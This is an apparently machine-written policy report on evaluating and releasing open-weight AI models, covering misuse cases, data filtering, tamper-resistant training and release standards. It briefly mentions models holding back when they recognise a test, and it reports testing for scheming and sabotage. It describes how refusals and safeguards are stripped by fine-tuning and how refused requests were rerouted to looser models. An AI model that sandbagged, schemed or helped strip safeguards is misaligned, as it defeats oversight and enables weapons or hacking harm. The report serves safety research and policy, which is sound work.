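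A score will also be too low if the model recognises the test and holds back, and testers may not be able to tell this from a real lack of ability.

Most tests examine one model at a time, but attackers can combine several. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general AI agent and a specialised biological tool may together have capabilities that aren't apparent when testers evaluate each alone. The Forum is an industry body that helped fund Active Site's trial.

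People already combine models. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a platform that gave users access to Claude in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Claude rejected a request, the platform sent it to another model with looser safeguards. Anthropic also found a military researcher in China who connected targeting software built with Claude to a model running on an internal network. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss didn't cover such combinations.

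Testers may also be studying the wrong people, since both recent trials recruited novices. Trained biologists already have the hands-on skill that those novices lacked, and AI might save them months of reading and planning even if it does little for beginners. No one seems to have published a randomised trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists in a laboratory.

### The misuse that a provider can see

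Evidence from actual misuse could partly settle how well test scores predict harm, and most of it comes from companies that host their own models. Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an attacker started with a single stolen login token and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting data from a software company's customers.

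Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, these operations didn't involve Anthropic's most capable models. Many relied on stolen passwords and deceptive emails rather than newly built exploits. Anthropic argues that the greater danger is that attackers can work faster and against more targets at every stage. If so, a low score on a test such as ExploitBench offers only limited reassurance, because many attackers don't need the skill it measures.

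The biology cases are harder to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. The company described five in detail, all involving working scientists. One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu research. Anthropic's filters blocked that researcher from using its strongest models, so the researcher continued the work with weaker ones.

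Anthropic says it can't assert that any of these scientists intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The same research could lead to a vaccine. The cases show that scientists find Claude useful for work with dangerous applications, which the novice trials couldn't have shown, but not that anyone has made a weapon with it.

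None of this measures uplift as a trial does. Anthropic's investigators can see what an attacker did with Claude, but not what they would have done without it. The company also chose its most notable cases, and it benefits from showing that a provider can catch misuse. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, and these are linked to more than 70 deaths. Its records also can't show what would have happened without AI, and some of the attackers would probably have gone ahead anyway.

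### The misuse that nobody sees

The developer of a downloaded model would probably have seen none of these cases. Anthropic noticed the researcher in China through their use of Claude, and it would not have noticed someone who used only the internal model. The group in Yemen had also built simulation tools that work without Claude, so it could still use them after Anthropic banned its accounts.

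Before AI companies could watch for such activity, governments and outside investigators had to piece together evidence of weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. They still have to work this way when people use open-weight models. They might find a model on a seized computer or recognise its output in malware, but usually long after someone downloaded it.

Altered models are easier to count than cases of harm. CBS News found more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, but the count doesn't show whether anyone used the models to cause harm.

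The lack of confirmed cases is therefore very weak evidence that open-weight models are safe. If a developer detected only one in 100 serious misuses, it would have a 90% chance of missing all of the first ten. But poor detection is not evidence that serious misuse is already common.

### Should developers wait for evidence of harm?

One laboratory trial supports the view that test scores exaggerate the danger. By early 2025, AI was outscoring most virologists on a difficult written test, and forecasters expected it to more than double novices' success in the laboratory. But the trial recorded four successes with AI and five without it. A developer who took the written score as proof that any novice could make a virus would have been wrong.

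The opposing argument is that evidence of harm will come too late to be useful, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. Even trials are slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If the gap in biology is similar, open-weight models as capable as those in a trial could be available by the time its results are published.

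The sceptics have the better evidence about novices using the models of mid-2025. That evidence doesn't cover trained scientists or the much stronger models of 2026, because no one has run laboratory trials with either. A developer who cites the 2025 result to show that a new model is harmless is assuming that a year of progress hasn't made models more dangerous.

Researchers could reduce the delay by testing the best closed models in the laboratory with their safeguards off, before open-weight models catch up. Thinking Machines proposes that developers first let the public use a model under monitoring, to see how people misuse it before the weights are released. That would probably catch careless users and show which tasks attract them, but the most careful attackers could wait until they can download the model.

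## Can safeguards be built to survive modification?

Attackers would gain much less from downloading a model if its safeguards kept working after they altered it. Researchers have tried two main ways to achieve this. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model so that later attempts to alter it fail. Both methods aim to increase tamper resistance, the amount of modification a safeguard withstands before it fails.

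Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make safeguards difficult to remove. Researchers usually measure this difficulty in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training algorithm adjusts the weights once. Ordinary safety fine-tuning usually fails within dozens of steps.

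### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The strongest evidence for data filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained several language models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents about biological threats from the training data.

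The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist, which another AI model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these words stay in the training data. A small language model then checks the rest and removes those that seem likely to contain the unwanted knowledge, so a leaflet about covering your cough can stay in even if it mentions pathogens. About 92% of documents pass the first stage, which helped keep the computing power used for filtering below 1% of that needed for training.

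O'Brien and colleagues compared a strict filter with a more lenient one. The strict filter dropped everything the blocklist flagged, which was about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of a smaller final set. The lenient filter did the same for the main documents, but it also applied the second stage to the final set and dropped only 5% of it.

A model can score 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, nearly twice the score from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering did no noticeable damage to their general knowledge or common sense.

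The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology text related to threats. The filtered models resisted all 10,000 training steps, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either. The same harmless training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals on forbidden subjects. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore much less likely to make it dangerous by accident.

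### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if the user provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when they could read the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of safeguards survived when the testers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

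O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in this situation, because a user who can find the paper can read it. This is fair for an expert, but a novice may not understand the paper or know which one to look for. The test doesn't show that a filtered model could solve either problem, because finding an answer in a short summary is much easier than combining several papers to explain a failed experiment. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better than non-experts and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models. Tse and colleagues are more pessimistic about models that learn well from their prompts, because a prompt can restore knowledge that a developer has successfully removed.

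The amount of fine-tuning was also small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $130 at the rental price Tom's Hardware reported. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money. They put more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good training material, because creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 and more dangerous material would require rarer expertise. That difficulty might stop an individual, but not the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined. No one knows how much good data an attacker would need.

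The team also trained its models on documents containing false biology, hoping this would work better than leaving them ignorant of the subject. It didn't, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect they taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI got a much less encouraging result. When it trained gpt-oss, it cut several sets of biology data roughly in half. It then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way, to stop refusing, and compared them. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology, but OpenAI found that its performance was "not off trend".

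The two results are compatible because halving the data on a subject is very different from removing nearly all of it. Suppose ten documents explain a technique. If a developer drops half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all ten is about one in 1,000. If a filter removes 99% of the relevant documents, the chance is about 90%. The developer might instead halve the data by showing the model each document half as often, which would remove no facts.

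OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways that affect their biology scores, while O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data. Model size could matter too, because a larger model may learn a fact from fewer examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

The gpt-oss comparison tested only the effect of halving the biology data, so Casper and colleagues go too far in citing it as a case of filtering being ineffective. OpenAI had also reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material, and the comparison doesn't show what that filter achieved. OpenAI suggests that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology data, since having less seems to have made little difference. This is plausible for more of the same data, but not necessarily for material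 that gpt-oss was never trained on.

### What Evo 2 could relearn

Filtering can also fail when closely related material stays in the data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals and plants) from the training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could undo the effects of this exclusion. Their BioRiskEval framework measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how harmful a virus is.

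The researchers trained the seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on a group of related virus species but held one species back. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100 chip, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. More distant relatives were harder to predict. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the next larger grouping, 1,000 steps reduced prediction error by about 20% in one virus family, but the error was still higher than on harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

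About 29 chip-hours of training also improved Evo 2's predictions about mutations. Their correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 means a perfect match in ranking. This greatly narrowed the gap with ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

Some of the ability was available without retraining. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the signals inside the original Evo 2, and it predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the unfiltered model did. Wei, Siegel and Henderson conclude from this, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, that the dangerous knowledge was never truly gone. That slightly overstates the evidence, because some of the statistical model's accuracy may have come from the 5,600 laboratory measurements it was trained on.

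The recovered ability was also modest. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranking, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson call it far too low for reliable misuse. The data on how harmful a virus is came only from influenza A.

Evo 2 was easier to retrain than the *Deep Ignorance* models for at least two reasons. Related viruses have similar sequences, so a model trained on some of them also learns about others. The missing data is also easy to get because it is already in public databases. An attacker doesn't have to pay experts to write anything, so the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow attackers down hardly exists for Evo 2.

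### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering training data works best on knowledge that appears in few documents and that a model can't work out from the rest. Specialist facts about pathogens often meet both conditions. The skills needed for hacking mostly don't, because they overlap with ordinary programming. A programmer who fixes a memory error and an attacker who exploits it both have to understand why it happens. If a million documents cover that skill, a filter that catches 99% of them still leaves 10,000 in the training data.

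A stricter filter would do more damage, because removing everything that teaches a model to find security flaws would also make it worse at repairing them. Defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive and defensive security as an open problem for filtering.

Models can also learn to hack through practice if a developer rewards working exploits, even without documents about hacking. GLM-5.3's improvement came from post-training alone, so filtering the pre-training data would not have prevented it. A biology model has no equally cheap way to practise laboratory work.

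Filtering is also a poor substitute for teaching a model to refuse. Other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a biological technique, but not to be abusive or agree to help with a crime. It can pick up those habits from almost anything people write.

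### Training a model to resist tampering

The other approach works on a model that has already learned the dangerous material. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for several steps. The developer measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do worse, repeating this process hundreds of times with different attacks.

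Filling a model with random numbers would also make it impossible to misuse, so the method has to preserve useful abilities as well. At each round, it tries to reduce the total:

λ₁ × (success of the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (ability lost on harmless material)

The two λ values set the balance. A higher λ₁ gives more protection and a higher λ₂ keeps the model more useful.

The safeguard built by Tamirisa and colleagues depended heavily on how they measured an attack's success. When they used a measure based on earlier work, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. After they switched to another measure, the model eventually disrupted the whole simulated attack. A safeguard can therefore look strong in a short test and fail in a longer one.

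Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many unlike those used in training, and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. This was a large improvement on earlier safeguards at the time.

O'Brien and colleagues report that two other teams, Xiangyu Qi's and Che's, found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published a critique of how researchers measure the durability of safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite Qi's work for two broader problems: results depend heavily on an attack's exact settings, and a safeguard can resist some attacks but fail against others. Even a safeguard that resists twenty-six attacks can be defeated by one that its developer didn't anticipate.

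### What newer tests found

Hossain and colleagues have since compared several such defences under the same conditions in TamperBench, trying 40 variations of each attack. On their harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the public TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the original. But its accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro was 18%, compared with 45% for the original. About eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Much of the drop in harmfulness may therefore have come from the model's loss of ability.

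Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four other defences made almost no difference on the two models that had been through post-training. The remaining two cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and the models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after tampering.

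A defence tested only against a weak attack can look much more effective than it is, as results for a defence called Booster show. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps on mostly harmless data, and it reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of Booster they tried left a score of at least 0.82.

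Casper and colleagues find that developers often report that their safeguards withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguard, the best survive only several hundred training steps. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the most advanced methods for making models forget. They also describe research on safeguards with mathematical guarantees, but no one has demonstrated these on a leading model.

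The evidence for filtering is therefore stronger, at least for biology. But TamperBench didn't test filtered models, and O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, so no one has compared the two directly. Developers can also combine the approaches. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering plus circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but it failed when the testers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

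### What a durability claim should report

The claim that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" means little without details of the test. The table compares what is known about TAR and the filtered models.

| | TAR | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, prompts, changes to internal signals, and supplied text |
| Budget | Hundreds of steps | 10,000 steps, about 34 chip-hours |
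| Attempts | Up to 26 attacks | Four runs of harmful fine-tuning |
| Capability kept | Good in the original tests, poor in later ones | No noticeable loss, but in small models |
| Testers | The developers, then at least three other teams | The developers, who released the models for others to test |

Testers should include fine-tuning on harmless data and combinations of attack methods, since both have broken safeguards that survived a single malicious attack. If a model's training data was filtered, they should also test it after giving it the information that was removed.

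Developers who claim that a safeguard survives modification should report the attack budget they tested in money, computing time and training data, as well as training steps. Steps vary in size, so a safeguard that survives 10,000 of them may still be removable by someone with $1,000. The data may cost far more than the computing, so developers should also report where the testers got it.

The number of attempts matters because an unlucky choice of settings can make an attack fail. If 5% of the possible settings would break a safeguard, four random attempts have only a 19% chance of finding one that works, while 40 attempts have an 87% chance. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with only four runs of harmful fine-tuning, although they tuned their attacks beforehand. They acknowledge that other attacks might do better.

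Testers should measure the model's general ability both after adding the safeguard and after the attack. A large drop before any attack means that the safeguard itself makes the model less capable for ordinary users, as with TAR.

As of 2025, several companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Independent testers need those details and the freedom to choose their own attacks. Other researchers found weaknesses in TAR by trying attacks that its developers hadn't, which was possible because the developers had released their code and models.

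## What test result justifies releasing the weights, and who checks it?

No safeguard has yet survived every attack that testers have tried, so a decision to release weights has to be based on what the model can do without its safeguards. There are two main standards for that decision. Under the marginal standard, a developer may release a model if it adds little to the risk from what is already available. Under the absolute standard, some capabilities are too dangerous to release, whatever other developers have done.

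### Marginal and absolute standards

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, strongly influenced the marginal standard. It proposed six steps for judging whether open-weight models make a particular kind of misuse worse. An analyst names the threat, then describes how serious it already is without these models and what defences exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could cope with the added risk, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, and concluded that nobody yet had enough evidence to say how much risk open-weight models added.

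The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took a similar view in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it.

OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute standard, because it depends on what a model could do for a novice and doesn't change when a competitor releases something stronger. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) mixes absolute and marginal standards. Meta says it won't release a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and will stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" such an attack. Taken literally, "uniquely" makes the strictest level marginal, because a model wouldn't reach it if another model already had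 the same ability.

Both standards need a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the limit on a biology test is 50%, and a model without safeguards scores 44% on 100 questions. The margin of error is about ten points, so its true ability could be above the limit. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, this result isn't enough, and the model would need to get the same score on about 260 questions to rule that out. If critics have to show that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it on the same result.

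### How small steps cross a threshold

Suppose a model that scores 50% on a test could help a novice do serious harm, and the best open-weight model scores 30%. Developers agree on a marginal rule, which allows a release if the new model scores no more than four points above the best one available. Seven developers then each release a model that scores three points higher than the last. Every release follows the rule, but the seventh model scores 51%.

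| Release | Score | Increase | Marginal rule (up to 4 points) | Absolute limit (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3 points | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 36% | 3 points | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 39% | 3 points | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 42% | 3 points | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 45% | 3 points | Pass | Pass |
| 6 | 48% | 3 points | Pass | Pass |
| 7 | 51% | 3 points | Pass | Fail |

No developer broke the marginal rule, but the best available model is now 21 points better and over the limit. With a release every six weeks, that increase would take less than ten months. The developers might not notice the individual increases, because on a test with 400 questions, the difference between two scores near 40% has a margin of error of about seven points. Each developer could truthfully report no significant difference from the previous best.

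One remedy is to fix the baseline at the original 30%. If the rule then allowed a total increase of ten points, the fourth release would fail. But a marginal rule with a fixed baseline is the same as an absolute limit, in this case 40%. The disagreement is therefore over whether other developers' releases should count towards the baseline.

A marginal rule, which compares a new model with existing open-weight models, catches sudden jumps in capability. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 even though it beat the best earlier open-weight score on ExploitBench by more than 20 points and would have failed any reasonable marginal test for hacking.

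### Reasons to release anyway

The seventh developer could reply that a model scoring 48% is already public, so holding back the new one would prevent only the last three points of added capability, while users would lose all its benefits. This is a good argument about that one decision, but all seven developers can use it, and none of them has to consider how its own release changes the baseline for the next. Harm may also grow unevenly. If the last three points include the step where most attackers fail, they could add more harm than the previous 18.

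How dangerous a model is also depends on the defences against it. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world around it changes. For example, if companies learn to patch their software much faster, a strong hacking model might do less damage in two years than a weaker one would now. That is a reason to raise the limit when there is evidence of better defences, but not every time someone releases a stronger model.

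Withholding a model also deprives defenders of it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter from a group of companies, argues that many teams can find and fix more flaws than a few can, and that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. A developer could give trusted defenders private access instead, but it would have to decide who qualifies. A large bank probably would, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software might not.

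This argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can fix it and send out the fix, although the fix may never be installed on neglected networks. In his reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He says defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. The letter's example of defence is cybersecurity, and it doesn't mention biology. It would make sense to set an absolute limit for biology and give more weight to marginal risk and defenders' needs for hacking.

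The biggest practical problem with an absolute limit is that nobody knows where to set it. Written biology tests poorly predicted what novices achieved in a laboratory, so a limit based on them could block a useful model for no benefit or allow the release of a dangerous one. For a marginal comparison, testers only need to be able to tell which of two models is more capable.

### How much time does withholding buy?

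The value of holding a model back depends partly on how soon someone else will release an equally good one. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. In late 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months and expects it to stay there. The British and American government testers estimate a similar lag for hacking, four to seven months.

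These figures show roughly how long the public waits for an open-weight model that matches a new closed one. They may not apply to replacing an open-weight model that its developer withheld. That could take less time if other open-weight developers are close behind, or more if the developer is well ahead of them.

A delay of a few months is useful only if people use the time to prepare. When Google's Project Zero finds a flaw in another company's software, it normally gives the company 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. A three-month delay could therefore let defenders fix many of the flaws a new model can find, but it would do little to prepare a country for a new virus.

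### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines applied the marginal standard to two models it released in July 2026, Inkling (15 July) and Inkling-Small (30 July). Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly considered whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their ability to handle pictures and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make a harmful capability easier to use.

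Thinking Machines' own tests had three parts. The first tested what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, including tasks in which the models used tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company says the results were in line with those of other open-weight models on all three.

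Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI tried to make it break its developer's rules on misuse. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI, whose researchers also built the toolkit for measuring the safety gap, tried to bring out dangerous capabilities in hacking and the four kinds of weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme against its users, sabotage their work or recognise that it was being tested.

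The company's summary says that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, "where relevant," did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models. It doesn't specify which finding came from which tester. The omission matters most for FAR.AI's work, because a finding about safeguards is of little use in assessing a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

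Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. It reports that they provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company uses "uplift" loosely, since it describes comparing models with one another, not people with and without a model. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk because equal or stronger models were already available to download and defenders already had to deal with them.

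The conclusion is plausible. Inkling scored slightly below GLM-5.2 on Reflection AI's virology comparison, and well below it on several of the coding and reasoning tests that Thinking Machines Lab published. But readers can't check the most important part of the assessment, because the company left out:

- the scores on the weapons and hacking tests, before and after fine-tuning
- the data, money and computing power it used to remove the refusals
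- how often the altered models still refused
- which models it used for comparison, and whether it removed their refusals too
- what result would have stopped the release

Its account doesn't include the outside testers' own reports either. The safety scores it did publish all measure how the released models respond to harmful requests and to harmless requests that resemble them. On FORTRESS, a set of prompts designed to get dangerous help from a model, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. Inkling-Small scored 71.6%, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). These scores are relevant to people who use the official versions. But the company says that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model, so the published scores cover the part of its assessment that matters least to the worst case.

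### What other developers have reported

The table compares what eight developers reported about testing for one open-weight release each. "None found" means no known public result, though the company may still have done testing.

| Developer and model | Dangerous tasks | Safeguard removal | Outside testers | Published thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Biology and hacking, with scores | Yes, plus training to raise skill | SecureBio tested it, and METR and Daniel Kang reviewed the method | "High" defined in words, without cut-off scores |
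| Thinking Machines, Inkling (2026) | Weapons and hacking, without scores | Yes, without scores | Four organisations | None found |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (2026) | Hacking, with scores | None found | Selected security partners, no results found | None found for this release |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Weapons and hacking, without scores | None found | None found | Risk levels defined in words |
| Google, Gemma 3 (2025) | Knowledge of weapons, summarised as low | None found | None found | None found for Gemma |
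| Mistral (as of July 2025) | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (2026) | None found | None found | UK AISI and CAISI tested hacking | None found |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Of these releases, only OpenAI's has published scores from tests after safeguard removal. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a fixed threshold and with other open-weight models, so its case for release didn't depend only on the marginal standard.

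Companies that have a policy don't always report how they applied it. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework, which doesn't commit the company to publishing one. They found that, as of July 2025, Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type into its models, but no tests of dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in *Nature*, but only eight months after releasing the weights.

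The rows for Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek describe models from early 2025 or practices as of July 2025, so they may not reflect what those companies do now. The differences still support Özcan and colleagues' complaint that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives access to more people in steps and collects evidence at each step. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing the weights of four increasingly large versions between February and November.

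The Thinking Machines proposal starts with access through the developer's servers. Trusted defenders get access first, so they can find weaknesses and patch their systems. The developer can also let approved users fine-tune the model on its servers to build defensive tools. This creates more opportunity for misuse than ordinary access does, but the developer can still monitor users and cut them off. Approved safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings, and the public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights. The developer doesn't have to release the weights at the end, and a bad result at any stage is a reason to stop.

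Inkling doesn't seem to have gone through all these stages. Outside testers had early access, but the model card gives the same release date for hosted access, fine-tuning and downloadable weights.

Z.ai came closer to a staged release with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access in controlled environments during a two-week delay before it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. According to Axios, Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws in real software. Two weeks is very little time to fix that many, given that Project Zero allows 90 days to fix a single flaw.

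The delay also had a fixed end. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, Z.ai kept the promise it had made when it announced the model. A company that sets the release date before testing finishes will find it hard to act on a bad result. Z.ai retained one control in its licence, which requires some large companies that offer the model as a service to pass a security review, but this doesn't affect an attacker who runs the model privately.

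Most outside assessments of GLM-5.3, including those by Anthropic, CAISI and Irregular, were published after the weights were public, too late to affect the decision. Their findings can still warn defenders and help other developers decide about later models. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its planned release, but they had no power to delay the release.

Outside testing can influence a release only if the testers get the model early, have enough time to remove its safeguards, and report to someone who can block it. At present, only the developer can usually do that, and it also has an interest in launching the product.

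### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding rules. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open-weight models above that level have to meet these duties too. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its chapter on safety and security asks companies to:

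- test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation
- put as much effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities as realistic attackers could
- use safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they will release the model
- define measurable levels of risk and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable
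- bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluators are available
- give the EU's AI Office a report on the model

These requirements would cover most of the tests an open-weight model needs. But the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office doesn't approve models before release. Under the Act, the European Commission can later ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, which wouldn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Mistral committed to the code, according to Özcan and colleagues, while Meta publicly refused to sign it.

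The code also uses marginal reasoning in one place. A company doesn't have to follow the code's rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model is already available to download.

In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) is voluntary guidance. The second draft, from January 2025, recommends that developers assess the risk of misuse before releasing a model, compare that risk with what people could already do without the model, and have experts try to get past its safeguards. The draft warns that developers have very few ways to reverse a decision to publish weights, but it doesn't specify a score that should prevent release.

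California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or forbid a release because of a bad result. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes a similar approach and is due to come into force in January 2027.

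California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than in an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer just because another company's open-weight model would give the same one. This prevents the baseline from rising with each release, as it does in the example of the seven releases.

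However, the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. Even if every chip had run at about its top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second the whole time, the total would be 7.6 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of California's threshold. That total would also be below the EU's threshold, although the Commission can designate models below it. Computing power is easy to measure before anyone tests a model, but a law that relies on it can miss a capable open-weight model that was trained with relatively little.

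A Massachusetts bill could go further. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported a version requiring independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Tests every six months would suit a closed model, which the developer can still change, but only a test before release can affect the decision to release a model's weights.

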